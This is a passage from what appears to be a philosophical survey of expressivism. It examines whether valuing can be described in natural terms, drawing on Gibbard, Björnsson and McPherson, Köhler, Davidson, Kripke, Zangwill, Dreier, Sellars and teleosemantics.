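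Suppose that in one such society a dealer sells a lame horse as a sound one. His neighbours say that this was wrong. They look down on him rather than resent him, and when he sees what he has done he feels small and wants to hide. These people typically respond to wrongdoing with contempt and shame, where we respond with resentment and guilt. A visitor says that buyers should look after themselves and that there was nothing wrong with the sale, which seems to contradict the neighbours. On Gibbard's account it doesn't, because the neighbours have no plans for guilt or resentment and so have not judged the sale wrong.

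Gibbard's defenders might doubt that the feelings could change while everything else stayed the same. People who feel shame often withdraw, whereas people who feel guilt often try to make amends, so the two societies would probably develop different customs. Björnsson and McPherson reply that the example requires only that people in the two societies typically feel differently about clear wrongdoing. Some guilt may exist in the other society, as some shame exists in ours. They add that if the society is even possible, the connection between wrongness and guilt cannot be part of the meaning of "wrong". Gibbard has said that the children Nichols discusses have "near-moral" concepts, and he could say the same of the dealer's neighbours. But he would then have to deny that the visitor contradicts them, and that denial is hard to believe.

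Gibbard's account could be loosened so that judging an act wrong is planning to punish it in some way, whether by resentment, contempt or a fine. The recipe then produces a society whose members plan to prevent wrongdoing but have no particular interest in punishing it. If a farmer is about to divert a stream, his neighbours explain what will happen to their crops and point out that nobody will want to share a harvest with him afterwards. The point about the harvest is a prediction of how people will protect themselves. It would be a sanction only if they meant to punish him or teach him a lesson. The neighbours still seem to disagree with someone who thinks the farmer is permitted to divert the stream, and to differ from us only about how to deal with people like him.

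An expressivist could loosen the description again to include plans to prevent an act. But a mother may plan to stop her son wearing a hideous tie to a wedding without thinking that wearing it is morally wrong. Blackburn accepts that moral attitudes take many forms, including disdain and colourless administrative controls, and he doubts that any strict definition is possible. But people also feel disdain for bad spelling, so he still needs to say which cases of disdain are moral judgements.

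He suggests looking at how the attitude came about, and Antti Kauppinen has worked out this idea in detail. In his view, moral disapproval typically results from imagining how an unbiased and informed person would feel in the position of those whom the act affects. Björnsson and McPherson respond by imagining a society that reaches its verdicts by weighing everyone's preferences. Its members end up just as angry as we are and argue with us in the same words, so reaching their verdicts differently does not seem to prevent them from disagreeing with us.

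### A state that its function holds together

Björnsson and McPherson think it is roughly right that no single feature is essential and that a state is a moral judgement if it has enough of the usual ones. But they find this account shallow because it doesn't explain why these features matter or why they go together. They begin with the typical case, which has five features.

Suppose Clara judges that it was wrong of her brother to read a friend's letters. She wishes he had not done it. She accepts the judgement rather than merely feeling that he did wrong, just as someone might believe that a stick in water is bent rather than merely see it look bent. She is also willing to argue with anyone who disagrees. A critic's judgement that an actor ruined a play may have all three features. Two other features of Clara's judgement are more distinctive. It rests on the belief that her brother knowingly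 risked harming someone, or crossed a boundary on which people's cooperation depends. It also disposes her to what Björnsson and McPherson call social hostility. She may be cold to her brother until he apologises, and a little cold to anyone who sees nothing wrong with what he did. The critic's judgement rests on how the performance struck him, and mostly affects which plays he sees and recommends.

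Björnsson and McPherson conjecture that these features go together because they jointly protect cooperation. Showing hostility to a cheat is risky for one person, since the cheat may retaliate. If others join in, each of them risks less and the cheat has more to fear. This would explain why Clara's coldness extends to people who shrug the matter off. On their account, someone who visibly feels guilty is already under inner pressure to behave better, so others can be less hostile, which makes guilt worth learning. The explanation resembles Gibbard's account of the hunters, and both are hypotheses about human psychology with little direct evidence so far.

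The typical case does not yet cover the dealer's neighbours. Björnsson and McPherson argue that if moral discussion serves to align people's attitudes, it helps to include people with somewhat unusual attitudes, because argument may bring them closer to everyone else. People like Clara should therefore be generous about who counts as making a moral judgement. The dealer's neighbours and the farmer's neighbours care about harm, give reasons and discourage the acts they call wrong, so Clara can argue with both. She would find it harder to argue with people who object to harm only when its victims belong to a religious elite, and she might hesitate over whether they have a moral view at all. Philippa Foot imagined a man who thinks it fundamentally good to clasp one's hands three times a day, and denies that it does any further good. Moral argument would not change his mind, and most people are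 reluctant to call his opinion a moral one. He may still value hand-clasping, as the Schroeters' Andy does, because moral judgement is only one kind of valuing.

This does not explain why people sometimes attribute moral judgements to amoralists, since arguing with someone who does not care about morality is usually a waste of time. Björnsson and McPherson compare such people to cars and hearts that don't work. A wrecked car is still a car, and an unfinished car without a steering wheel is more or less a car too. A discouraged idealist resembles the wrecked car, and a child who is learning from her parents what is wrong but does not yet care resembles the unfinished one. The comparison also explains why people are less willing to attribute moral judgements to a whole society that has never cared about morality, because its judgements have not broken down and are not on the way to working.

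To get these results, Björnsson and McPherson give up the usual expressivist assumption that everyone in a moral disagreement has the same type of attitude. They allow that a state can count as a judgement of wrongness without involving any distinctive non-cognitive attitude, provided it rests on the usual moral grounds and responds to moral argument. They still consider the view non-cognitivist, because a practical function unifies the typical cases and explains why people count the others as judgements of wrongness too. But an expressivist who accepts this view can no longer say that the visitor and the dealer's neighbours disagree simply because one rejects the attitude that the others hold. She has to add that they take part in a practice whose function is to align their attitudes.

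This explains why people would treat the neighbours as disagreeing with the visitor, but it is less clear that it explains what their disagreement consists in. A realist could also accept the whole explanation of why people are generous. Björnsson and McPherson reply that realists will struggle to offer an equally good explanation, because if moral words stand for properties, it is puzzling that people ignore differences in which properties the words stand for. Elliott and Isserow dispute this in *Moral Kombat*, arguing that disagreements between communities create no special difficulty for analytic naturalism, a realist view on which moral claims can be analysed in natural terms.

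The description is not quite in natural terms either. Psychologists can study wishes, coldness and beliefs about harm, but Björnsson and McPherson also connect accepting a judgement with taking there to be adequate reasons for it, and taking something to be an adequate reason is a normative judgement. An expressivist would have to replace that part of the description with something like Gibbard's account of accepting a norm.

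### An attitude unlike any other

A more general form of the problem applies to every value judgement and does not depend on imaginary societies. Köhler (2014) sets it out as a dilemma in *Beyond Frege-Geach*. An account of the attitude should be informative, be compatible with naturalism, and match competent speakers' judgements about clear cases. If the attitude is unlike any other, it is hard to say anything useful about it. Judith Jarvis Thomson complained that if moral approval is just whatever people have when they believe a favourable moral sentence, the expressivist has told us nothing. It is also unclear how an attitude unlike any other would fit into a scientific account of the mind.

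Alternatively, expressivists can build valuing from familiar attitudes and describe it fully in natural terms. Critics then use Moore's open question argument against them. Someone can grant that Ruth desires to desire honesty and still wonder, without confusion, whether she values honesty. If such a question remains open whatever natural description is given, every such description seems to leave something out.

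Köhler replies that realists face the same dilemma. If they think value facts are unlike any others, they say little about them and give up naturalism. If they identify value facts with natural ones, Moore's question remains open. Expressivists can therefore borrow the answers realists have developed to Moore. The simplest is the parallel with water and H2O. Psychologists might discover which state valuing is, even if nobody could have worked it out from the meaning of the word.

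A second answer comes from Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, who developed an idea of Lewis's. The philosopher begins by collecting commonplaces about judging an act wrong, for example that people who judge an act wrong tend to avoid it and to be angry with those who do it. She removes any errors and inconsistencies and combines the rest into a single theory. She then replaces the name of the state with a variable. If *T*(*x*) means that *x* has all the causes, effects and other relations that the theory gives to judging an act wrong, her claim is:

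∃*x* (*T*(*x*) ∧ ∀*y* (*T*(*y*) → *y* = *x*))

In words, exactly one state has this role. The formula no longer mentions judging acts wrong, so it can define that state without circularity. The definition can be correct without seeming obvious, because people can use a word competently without being able to state the rules they follow, as with the grammar of their own language. The fact that Moore's question still feels open is therefore weak evidence against the definition.

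Köhler points out that the state with this role need not be one that psychologists already recognise. Valuing could be unlike any other attitude and still be informatively described by its role. This greatly weakens the complaint that such an attitude would be mysterious. This kind of description would also suit the specially normative states that Gibbard suspects people have.

Two difficulties remain. First, Köhler's sample commonplaces include a tendency to feel guilty. The dealer's neighbours don't have a state with that role, so Merli's recipe works against the role as it did against the attitude. The philosopher could leave guilt out, but she would then have to decide how much else to leave out. Second, to state the commonplaces about logic, such as that judging an act wrong conflicts with judging it not wrong, Köhler uses the idea of a commitment. He defines this as a state it would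 be irrational to be in without also being in, or avoiding, certain other states. His description of the role therefore uses the word "irrational", which a naturalist has yet to explain.

### Judgements as beliefs with a directing role

Köhler (2023), in *Expressivism, but at a Whole Other Level*, gives up the search for a special attitude and argues that value judgements are simply beliefs. In *Expressivism, Belief, and All That* (2017), he had accepted that they are beliefs but also classed them as motivating attitudes. He now thinks expressivism should be distinctive only in how it explains what gives these beliefs their content.

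Köhler starts from functionalism, the view that a state is a belief because of how it takes part in reasoning and combines with desires to produce action. The content of the belief depends on the details of that role. The belief that there is beer in the fridge typically arises when someone sees beer in the fridge, so an explanation of its content has to mention beer. But Köhler thinks the belief that lying is wrong gets its content from its place in reasoning and the way it directs other states, and that explaining this content does not require mentioning a property of wrongness that the belief detects.

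This is a good answer to the critic who said that a capacity for beliefs about what is rational evolved among the hunters. Köhler can agree with her but deny that such beliefs must track anything. He can also explain judgements that nobody can act on. Someone who thinks he ought to have gone to a different college cannot change that now, but the thought may lead to regret and stop him from choosing the same way again. It was awkward to describe this judgement as a plan or a desire. Köhler says that value judgements regulate other states in various ways, and that moral judgements regulate intentions and reactive attitudes, which are feelings such as resentment and gratitude towards others for how they behave.

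His account fits Nora well after her ten failed attempts to quit smoking. She believes that she should stop, and this belief still shapes her shame and her advice to her children, even though it no longer affects what she buys. The account also excludes the booing fan, provided that her booing expresses only irritation, which does not serve as a premise in reasoning.

Köhler's account has more trouble with the imaginary societies. The dealer's neighbours count as making moral judgements if contempt and shame are reactive attitudes. The farmer's neighbours have beliefs that regulate their intentions but may have little effect on their feelings towards wrongdoers. If a moral judgement has to regulate both, the account excludes these people. If regulating intentions is enough, it also includes a theatregoer who decides never to see another musical because she thinks musicals are ugly. Köhler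 admits that his account needs more detail about which judgements regulate which states, and when.

Köhler's theory of content makes the problem worse. If differences in role make for differences in content, the dealer's neighbours and the visitor may mean different things by "wrong", since their beliefs lead to different feelings, and then they are not contradicting each other. Köhler needs a way to say which differences in role matter. He could use Björnsson and McPherson's proposal to say that two roles are close enough if people whose beliefs play them can still bring their attitudes into line by moral argument. He would then be relying on the function of moral judgement as well as its causal role.

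Köhler removes the word "irrational" from the description. In his 2023 account, believing that lying is wrong conflicts with believing that it is not wrong because people who have one belief tend not to form the other, and tend to drop the first if they do. That is a causal claim, so a naturalist can accept it. But some people hold conflicting moral beliefs for years, and a purely causal description implies only that they have both beliefs, not that they have made a mistake. Köhler assumes that the roles that give beliefs their content can be described without norms, though he leaves open that these roles might be normative in some minimal sense.

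## The argument that valuing cannot be described in natural terms

Köhler assumes that a philosopher can describe the roles that give beliefs their content without mentioning norms. Critics who think that norms of rationality are part of valuing usually think they are part of belief and desire too, so they reject this assumption. If they are right, it makes little difference which state the expressivist chooses, because the objection applies to any state that is about something, including a desire to desire, a concern, a plan or a belief.

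The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Valuing is an attitude with content. Ruth's valuing is about honesty, which makes it different from valuing courage or money.
2. Having an attitude with content consists partly in being subject to norms of rationality. If Ruth values honesty and believes that a remark would mislead a friend, it would be to some extent irrational of her to make the remark.
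3. Nobody can state these norms in natural terms.
4. Therefore nobody can say fully in natural terms what valuing is.

Critics also charge that an expressivist who relies on these norms without explaining them has only moved the Platonic facts from ethics to psychology.

Hardly anyone disputes the premise that valuing has content. The controversial premises are that having an attitude consists partly in being subject to norms, and that these norms cannot be described in natural terms.

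### Finding other people rational

Donald Davidson asked how someone could work out what a stranger believes, wants and means, starting only from her behaviour and surroundings. As Lillehammer explains in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, Davidson thought that an interpreter has to make two assumptions. The first is that the stranger mostly responds to the same things the interpreter would respond to in her place. If she opens an umbrella as the rain starts, she has probably noticed the rain. The second is that her attitudes mostly fit together. Nobody can think that Harry is a bachelor without also thinking that he is an unmarried man. If Sheila proposes to Harry, she must want to get married, or want something else that she expects a proposal to bring about. Davidson took the standards for beliefs from formal logic and the standards for choices from decision theory, the mathematical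 theory of how choices depend on degrees of belief and desire.

Davidson accepted that people are not perfectly rational, but he thought that the less coherent a person's attitudes are, the less definite it is what she thinks. Marcia Cavell, in her introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004), describes how he allowed for self-deception. A mother may believe that her son is guilty and also believe that he is innocent if something in her mind keeps the two beliefs apart, but she cannot accept the single thought that he is both guilty and innocent.

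A simple bet shows how much an interpreter relies on assumptions of this kind. Rosa declines a bet that costs 1 euro and pays 3 euros if it rains tomorrow. If *p* is the probability she gives to rain, her expected gain from betting is 3*p* − 1 euros. Two possible explanations each imply that she declines. In the first, she wants money and puts the chance of rain at 20 per cent, so the bet is worth −0.40 euros to her and she does better by refusing. In the second, she wants money and puts the chance of rain at 80 per cent, so the bet is worth +1.40 euros to her, but she chooses the option she values less.

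More evidence can rule out the second explanation as it stands. Suppose someone offers Rosa the same bet for 50 cents. If she gives rain a 20 per cent chance and chooses what she values most, she will accept, because the bet is now worth +0.10. If she gives rain an 80 per cent chance and chooses what she values least, she will refuse again, because the bet is worth +1.90. If she accepts, an interpreter determined to find her perverse can revise the explanation and say that she gives rain a 20 per cent chance, wants to lose money, and chooses what she values least. The bet at 1 euro is then worth +0.40 to her, so she refuses it, and the bet at 50 cents is worth −0.10, so she accepts it.

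He can always do this. Let *u*(*a*, *s*) measure how much Rosa wants the outcome of option *a* if the world is in state *s*. The expected value of the option to her is:

*EU*(*a*) = Σₛ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*a*, *s*)

If the interpreter replaces *u* with −*u*, every expected value changes sign, and the option that had the highest value now has the lowest. So a person who always chooses what she values most behaves exactly like a person with the same beliefs and the opposite desires who always chooses what she values least. No series of choices, however long, can distinguish them. Asking Rosa what she wants does not settle the matter either, because an interpreter who counts her answer as evidence assumes that she wants to tell him the truth and chooses her words accordingly.

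To dismiss the perverse reading, the interpreter has to assume that Rosa is rational, in the sense that she generally chooses what she values most, given what she believes. He cannot discover her beliefs and desires first and then check the assumption against them. But the assumption can be about how she does choose rather than how she ought to. A naturalist can say that wanting money is, among other things, a state that tends to make people choose what they think will bring them money. A state that regularly led Rosa away from money would then not be a desire for it. This excludes the perverse reading without implying that the perverse Rosa would be making a mistake. The example is therefore good evidence that interpreters must treat people as largely rational, but much weaker evidence that norms are part of what attitudes are.

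Davidson did think that the standards of rationality are normative. According to Cavell, he held that words like "believes" rely on the interpreter's own norms of rationality in a way that the language of physics does not. Someone who knew everything about a creature's nerves would not yet have grounds for saying what it believes. Davidson also thought that a person who desires something implicitly judges it to have value. Lillehammer concludes that if this is right, philosophers such as Lewis and Blackburn cannot explain value in terms of desires described without evaluative words. Lewis rejected a Davidsonian account of how mind and value are related as "too good to be true".

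### What "plus" means

Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about content in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that someone has never added any number as large as 57. Kripke defines a function he calls "quus":

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

All the answers she has given so far fit both plus and quus. Now someone asks her for 68 + 57. The right answer is 125 if she has meant plus by "+", and 5 if she has meant quus. Kripke asks what makes it true that she meant plus.

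One objection to the view that she meant plus because she was disposed to answer "125" is that people are also disposed to make mistakes. Jamie Dreier, in the 2022 collection of essays on Gibbard, imagines someone who makes the same slip whenever she adds fifteen-digit numbers. If this person's dispositions fixed what she meant, she would be calculating some other function correctly rather than making mistakes in addition. Kripke concluded that "the relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive". If someone means plus, it follows that she should answer "125", but not that she will.

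The same problem affects valuing. Suppose that Ruth tends to lie when she is both tired and embarrassed. She may value honesty and sometimes fall short of it, or she may value honesty-except-when-tired-and-embarrassed and never fall short. Her tendency to lie fits the second description better, but most people would prefer the first because they think these lies go against her values. A naturalist can point out that she feels uneasy about the lies afterwards. But her unease may not always match her values either. She may also feel uneasy after keeping a friend's secret, although she does not think that keeping secrets is dishonest. Whichever disposition the naturalist relies on, it will sometimes fail to match what she values, and he needs to explain why those occasions do not count.

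The naturalist could appeal to what people would do in ideal conditions. As Paul Boghossian describes this reply in the same collection, a speaker means plus if she would give the sum whenever nothing could interfere with her thinking. She makes a mistake when her actual answer differs from her ideal one. But the naturalist has to specify the ideal conditions without defining them as the conditions in which she answers correctly. Boghossian denies that claims about meaning imply claims about what anyone ought to say, but he sees another difficulty. What a speaker means gives her a reason to use one word and not another, and she is aware of this reason. She usually has no idea what she would say in ideal conditions, so that cannot be the reason she is aware of. He adds that every theory of meaning faces this difficulty, not only theories about dispositions.

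Dreier gives a second reason to accept Kripke's conclusion. Two philosophers might agree about all of a speaker's dispositions, and about every causal connection between her words and the world, and still disagree about whether she means plus or quus. It is hard to say what they disagree about other than what she ought to answer. Dreier does not think this is conclusive, and a naturalist can reasonably resist it. Two biologists might agree about every organism in a region and still disagree about how many species it contains, but we would not infer from this that "species" is a word about what people ought to do.

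### Norms in the nature of attitudes

Davidson and Kripke began with the problem of finding out what someone thinks or means, but other philosophers argue directly from what attitudes are. Ralph Wedgwood, in *The Nature of Normativity* (2007), argues that nobody can explain what a belief or an intention is without saying something about when it would be rational or correct to have it. Zangwill, in *Normativity and the Metaphysics of Mind* (2009), defends what he calls Normative Essentialism, the view that attitudes have certain normative properties essentially. On this view, for example, a desire for something essentially makes it rational to intend that thing.

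Comparing seeing with imagining makes this plausible. If Macbeth seems to see a dagger in front of him, he has some reason to believe that a dagger is there, but if he merely imagines one, he has no such reason. The two states may have the same content, but they seem to differ partly in what they make it rational to believe.

Zangwill limits his claim in ways that protect it from easy objections. The norms he has in mind relate a person's attitudes to one another, so his claim does not depend on whether truth is a norm for beliefs. Other considerations can outweigh these norms. If Macbeth knows that he is hallucinating, then all things considered he should not believe in the dagger, although his experience still counts slightly in favour of believing in it. Psychologists have found a great deal of irrational thinking, but Normative Essentialism is compatible with any amount of it, because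 a person who breaks the norms of rationality is still subject to them.

Zangwill distinguishes a strong version of the view from a weak one. On the strong version, having an attitude simply is being subject to certain norms. On the weak version, the attitude has its own nature, and the norms apply because of that nature. Similarly, the angles of a flat triangle necessarily add up to 180 degrees, but a triangle is defined as a figure with three straight sides, not by the sum of its angles.

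He once held the strong version and now prefers the weak one, for a good reason. People think that norms apply to a person because of her attitudes. If Rosa intends to catch a train and believes she must leave now to catch it, she ought to intend to leave now, and she ought to because of what she intends and believes. If having those attitudes were nothing more than being subject to such norms, the attitudes would not explain why the norms apply to her.

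The weak version gives the objection much less support than the strong one. Zangwill says that the nature of an attitude is not itself normative, and he thinks a physicalist can accept his view. Boghossian makes a similar point about perception. Seeing that something is red can, perhaps necessarily, justify believing that it is red, but a person can understand what it is for something to look red without understanding anything normative. Valuing may likewise always bring norms with it and still have a nature that psychologists can describe in their own terms.

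But the expressivist would still have to explain why valuing, described in natural terms, makes some further attitudes rational and others irrational. Zangwill thinks that anyone who knows Rosa's intention and her belief about the train can deduce that she rationally ought to intend to leave. This conflicts with the principle, usually credited to Hume, that nobody can deduce an "ought" from an "is". Zangwill accepts the principle for morality but rejects it for rationality. An expressivist who agrees with him has described valuing in natural terms but has not given the required explanation. Zangwill himself concludes against expressivism, because he thinks that expressivism about rational norms is self-defeating.

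### Whether the norms could be natural

Many norms do not threaten naturalism, and Heal gives two examples in *Mind and Value*. By convention, people ought to wear dark clothes to a funeral, but a mourner can accept this and not care. A naturalist can describe the convention as an anthropologist would, and need say nothing more. People also ought to keep sharp edges from pressing against their skin. Almost everyone cares about this, but only because edges cut and people don't want to be cut. Heal thinks a naturalist should worry about an "ought" only if nobody can accept it without caring about it, and if it does not derive from a goal that a person might not have had.

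Norms of rationality seem unlike the funeral convention. Suppose Rosa says that she intends to catch the train, that she must leave now to catch it, and that she therefore ought to leave. If she then asked what that had to do with her, it would be hard to understand what she meant. A naturalist might hope that the norms are more like the advice about sharp edges. Perhaps people ought to avoid inconsistent beliefs because such beliefs lead to bad decisions, which frustrate their desires. However, this explanation mentions desires, which according to the objection already depend on norms. It also assumes that people ought to do what will satisfy their desires. Papineau (1999), a naturalist, says that he at first took it for granted that a person who wants something ought to do what is necessary to get it, but came to think that naturalists have to explain this too.

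Some naturalists have proposed natural explanations of rationality. Zangwill discusses Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is rational if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs. A similar theory of choice would call an intention rational if it came from a process that tends to satisfy the person's desires. Reliability is a natural property that psychologists can measure. The usual objection is that a brain in a vat, to which a computer feeds false experiences, could reason impeccably and still be wrong about almost everything. Some philosophers conclude that rationality consists in relations among a person's own attitudes, and those relations may be natural too. Zangwill points out that both theories are about what it takes to meet the norms of rationality, whereas his own claim is about being subject to them. But he also thinks that whatever makes a norm apply must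 determine what counts as meeting it, so a good theory of either should be relevant to the other.

These proposals are disputed, but they make it hard to insist that nobody could ever state the norms in natural terms, so the objector needs an argument that the whole approach is mistaken. *Naturalizing the Normative* (1991), a University of Michigan dissertation, attempts this by combining the work of Kripke and Davidson with arguments from ethics. It proposes that attitudes have an essential capacity to "define a context of reasons", which no naturalist reduction can adequately capture. For instance, once Rosa believes that it will rain, taking an umbrella makes sense for her, and we do not seem to learn this from a list of her belief's causes and effects. This is a reasonable description of what a naturalist must explain, but, as with Moore's open question, the fact that the list seems to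 leave something out is not enough to show that it does.

### Four claims about norms and attitudes

Philosophers who say that the mind is normative may mean any of several things. At least four claims need separating.

1. *Norms guide attribution.* To find out whether Rosa believes that it will rain, people rely on assumptions about what a rational person would think and do.
2. *Norms constitute attitudes.* Part of what it is for Rosa to believe that it will rain is that certain norms apply to her.
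3. *The concept of an attitude is normative.* To say that Rosa believes it will rain is partly to say something about what she ought to think.
4. *Norms are non-natural facts.* What Rosa ought to think, given her other attitudes, is a fact that does not consist in anything natural.

The claim about attribution is the best supported and the easiest for a naturalist to accept. Doctors rely on thermometers to find out whether a patient has a fever, but a fever does not consist of thermometer readings. Similarly, Rosa's bet shows that interpreters need to assume rationality, but it does not settle what they are finding out when they do.

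The claim about concepts would affect Gibbard's strategy of explaining value judgements by describing the people who make them. When the anthropologist wrote "Ruth values honesty" in her notebook, she seemed to be giving a plain description. If the concept of valuing is normative, she was partly saying how Ruth ought to think, although she still did not endorse honesty. Gibbard came to accept a view of this kind about meaning, and in *Meaning and Normativity* (2012) he argues that claims about what words mean imply claims about what people ought to believe. Given what "nothing" means, for example, a person ought not to believe both that snow is white and that nothing is white. But he holds that only the concept is normative, and that the property it picks out is natural. Davidson's position was similar in one respect, since according to Cavell he thought that mind and body differ in the concepts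 people use to classify things, not in the kinds of things there are.

There is some evidence against the claim about concepts. Someone who calls a holiday good must accept that something else about it, such as the weather or the company, makes it good. If "believes" were normative in the same way, anyone who says that Rosa believes something would have to accept that some more basic fact about her makes this true. But millions of people think that minds do not depend on bodies, and some think that mind is the most basic thing there is. As Blackburn observed, it is implausible that they all misunderstand psychological words. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen has used a similar argument against Zangwill, who replies that it affects only the strong version of his view. On the weak version, saying that Rosa has a belief is not a normative judgement, although normative judgements follow from it.

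The objection to naturalistic expressivism needs more than the claim that the concept of valuing is normative. Even if that claim is true, valuing itself could be a natural state, and psychologists could then describe it in other words, as chemists can describe water. To rule this out, the objector has to say that norms constitute attitudes, in the strong sense that being subject to the norms is part of the attitude and not a consequence of it. She also has to say that the norms do not consist in anything natural, because otherwise describing what they consist in would complete the description of valuing.

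So the objection assumes that there are non-natural norms, which a naturalist has no reason to grant at the start. *Naturalizing the Normative* disputes this diagnosis, arguing that it is a mistake to think such arguments show only that our concepts are irreducible. An objector could also make the more modest claim that until somebody explains in natural terms what it is to be subject to a norm of rationality, nobody has explained in natural terms what it is to value something. This does not prove that naturalism is false, but it challenges any expressivist whose description of valuing relies on the word "rational".

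### The charge of Platonism about rationality

Expressivists often rely on facts about meaning. According to Railton (2009), the idea behind Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* is that natural facts, along with facts about language and meaning, may be all that our normative practices require, so that it would be pointless to search for normative facts as well. But if facts about meaning are themselves normative, an account that relies on them still relies on normative facts. Railton (1992), in *Nonfactualism about normative discourse*, notes that many concepts, including "meaning" and "reason for action", have both explanatory and normative uses. If the meaning of each word also depends on the meanings of the others, normativity spreads through all of language. Gibbard may then be unable to draw the line between facts and values that his theory needs.

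Putnam's famous paper *Why reason can't be naturalized* (1982) criticises attempts to reduce notions such as justified belief to materialistic ones. It concerns the theory of knowledge, not expressivism. In a passage that appears in *Hilary Putnam on Thinking and Normativity*, Putnam argues that people who deny that any thought is right or wrong refute themselves, since they have to treat their own denial as right. He writes that thinkers are committed to "some kind of correctness which is substantial", and so "there is no eliminating the normative". Expressivists can agree that nobody should stop calling thoughts right or wrong. They would object only to the word "substantial", if it means that correctness is more than they can explain. Putnam would need a further argument to show that norms which thinkers cannot give up must also hold independently of nature.

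Gibbard's 1990 book set out mainly to explain the word "rational", and he tried to do so without relying on any facts about rationality. He held that calling something rational does not state a matter of fact. Sinnott-Armstrong notes that Gibbard even explained what is wrong with inconsistency by its practical disadvantages, since others may stop taking people seriously if they contradict themselves. A critic who wants to accuse this theory of Platonism has to examine its account of accepting a norm. Someone may accept a norm against lying, or a norm against lying except when tired and embarrassed. If only facts about what it is rational for her to think can settle which one she accepts, the theory depends on such facts after all.

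By 2012 Gibbard was using the word "ought" to explain what "ought" means. He acknowledged that this might look like "an elaboration of non-naturalism" rather than a version of expressivism. Dreier considers why that would be a problem. He does not think the explanation is viciously circular, because Gibbard uses "ought" to explain what it is to judge that someone ought to do something, not what makes it the case that she ought to do it. The explanation would not help a person who understood no normative words, but this is not a special fault, since nobody can explain words like "and" and "if" to someone who understands no logical words either.

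Dreier accepts that expressivists and realists differ in how they explain moral judgements, and he locates the problem in this difference. An astronomer has to mention Antares to explain what it is to believe that Antares is a red star. Similarly, a non-naturalist realist has to mention wrongness to explain what it is to believe that lying is wrong. An expressivist mentions only a state of mind, such as a plan. Dreier then shows what happens if descriptions of states of mind are themselves normative, using "okay" as the basic normative word.

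1. To judge that an act is okay in a situation is to allow it in one's plans for that situation.
2. To allow an act in one's plans is to be in a state that it is okay to combine with certain other states, and not okay to combine with others.
3. So to judge that an act is okay is to be in a state that it is okay to combine with certain other states, and not okay to combine with others.

The explanation of what it is to judge something okay now uses the word "okay". If a theory is realist about whatever facts it needs in order to explain people's judgements, then expressivism seems to be a kind of realism about what is okay.

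Some realists could easily accept this result. A naturalistic realist thinks that normative facts are natural facts, so she can mention them when she describes the mind and remain a naturalist. Dreier notes that expressivists seem to lack this option, because they set out to explain normative judgements without using normative facts.

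## Replying that valuing is one natural state among others

Dreier's explanation uses the word "okay" because it describes a plan by saying which other states are okay to combine with it. An expressivist can avoid this by denying that being subject to norms is part of having an attitude. Valuing would then be a natural state like thirst or a fear of dogs, and a psychologist could describe it completely without saying what anyone ought to think. Expressivists may need this reply more than other naturalists do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content*, Frank Jackson argued in 2000 that if "rational" is a normative word, non-cognitivists cannot accept that belief is subject to constraints of rationality.

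### Describing people who say "ought"

In 1957 Wilfrid Sellars formulated a naturalist thesis that someone could in principle describe the whole world without using the word "ought", including the people who use the word and the states of mind they express with it. Jim O'Shea, writing in the *Proceedings of the Graduate Philosophy Conference on Normativity* (2009), explains the thesis by distinguishing between using a word and mentioning it. The anthropologist who describes Ruth could likewise mention the word, by recording that Ruth applies "ought" to telling the truth, without using it to say what anyone ought to do.

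Sellars knew that many everyday descriptions contain an implicit "ought". Calling a man a criminal describes him, but a full explanation of the word would have to mention what people ought not to do. "Ruth values honesty" may be a description of this kind. Sellars's thesis allows for that, since it requires only that some other description of Ruth contain no "ought", stated or implied.

Sellars is difficult for a naturalist to rely on, however, because he also held that all use of concepts is essentially normative, and that to call a state knowledge is to place it "in the logical space of reasons" rather than to describe it empirically. Some philosophers he influenced, including Robert Brandom and John McDowell, keep this part of his view and give up the claim about science. O'Shea thinks Sellars meant to keep both. In Sellars's words, "Espousal of principles is reflected in uniformities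 of performance." Members of a community accept that one ought to call red things "red", and that one ought to do a thing after saying "I will do it now". They train their children to follow these rules and correct one another, so their speech falls into regular patterns. A scientist can record the patterns and trace them to the training without accepting the rules. On O'Shea's reading, nobody could translate talk of reasons into talk of these patterns, but science could still explain everything people do when they reason.

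David Papineau makes a similar point in his part of the symposium *Normativity and Judgement* (Papineau and Tanney 1999). He grants that people could not make assertions without a rule that one should say only what is true. But utterances count as assertions because speakers accept this rule, whether or not it is a good one. In this respect the rule is like the custom of wearing dark clothes to a funeral.

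Both philosophers explain how a naturalist can describe a rule without endorsing it. But accepting a rule is itself an attitude with content, and it is very close to valuing. A naturalist who wants to explain attitudes in general has to start with something simpler than that.

### Functions and malfunctions

Biologists can say that a heart is pumping badly without saying what it ought to do. Animals have hearts today because past hearts kept animals alive by pumping blood. Hearts also make a noise, but the noise doesn't explain why animals have them. The heart's function is therefore to pump blood, and a heart that fails to do so is malfunctioning even though it is still a heart.

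Papineau and R. G. Millikan have applied this idea to the mind in teleosemantics. Papineau's version begins with the actions that a belief leads to. Suppose Rosa is thirsty, and one of her beliefs sends her to the kitchen. The trip will satisfy her desire if there is water in the kitchen. The belief therefore represents that there is water there, and is true if there is. On this theory, natural selection shaped our beliefs to match such conditions, and a false belief fails to do what beliefs are for.

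The same approach can explain why people's attitudes mostly fit together. Animals whose desire for water regularly led them away from water would have died young. This would explain why Davidson's interpreter is right to expect people to be largely rational. We should also expect some attitudes not to fit together, because all organs sometimes fail. Valuing might have a function too, perhaps the coordination that Gibbard described in his story of the hunters.

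A critic may object that "function" is itself a normative word, since a thing with a function is supposed to do something. Some defenders of teleosemantics encourage this objection by calling functions "biological norms". Papineau rejects the label if it implies any kind of "ought". He points out that human knuckles may have evolved partly for hitting people, and nobody should conclude that we ought to hit people with them. This is a good answer, but if functions imply nothing about what ought to happen, then calling a false belief a malfunction does not explain why anyone should avoid it. Papineau explains that separately, as advice to people who want the truth.

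A second objection is that functions leave it unclear what a state is about. Frogs snap at small dark moving things, which in a pond are mostly flies. Natural selection may have shaped the frog to detect flies, food, or small dark things, and its evolutionary history seems to fit all three descriptions. Papineau's version of the theory can narrow the choice, because being fed satisfies a hungry frog, and a lead pellet would not feed it.

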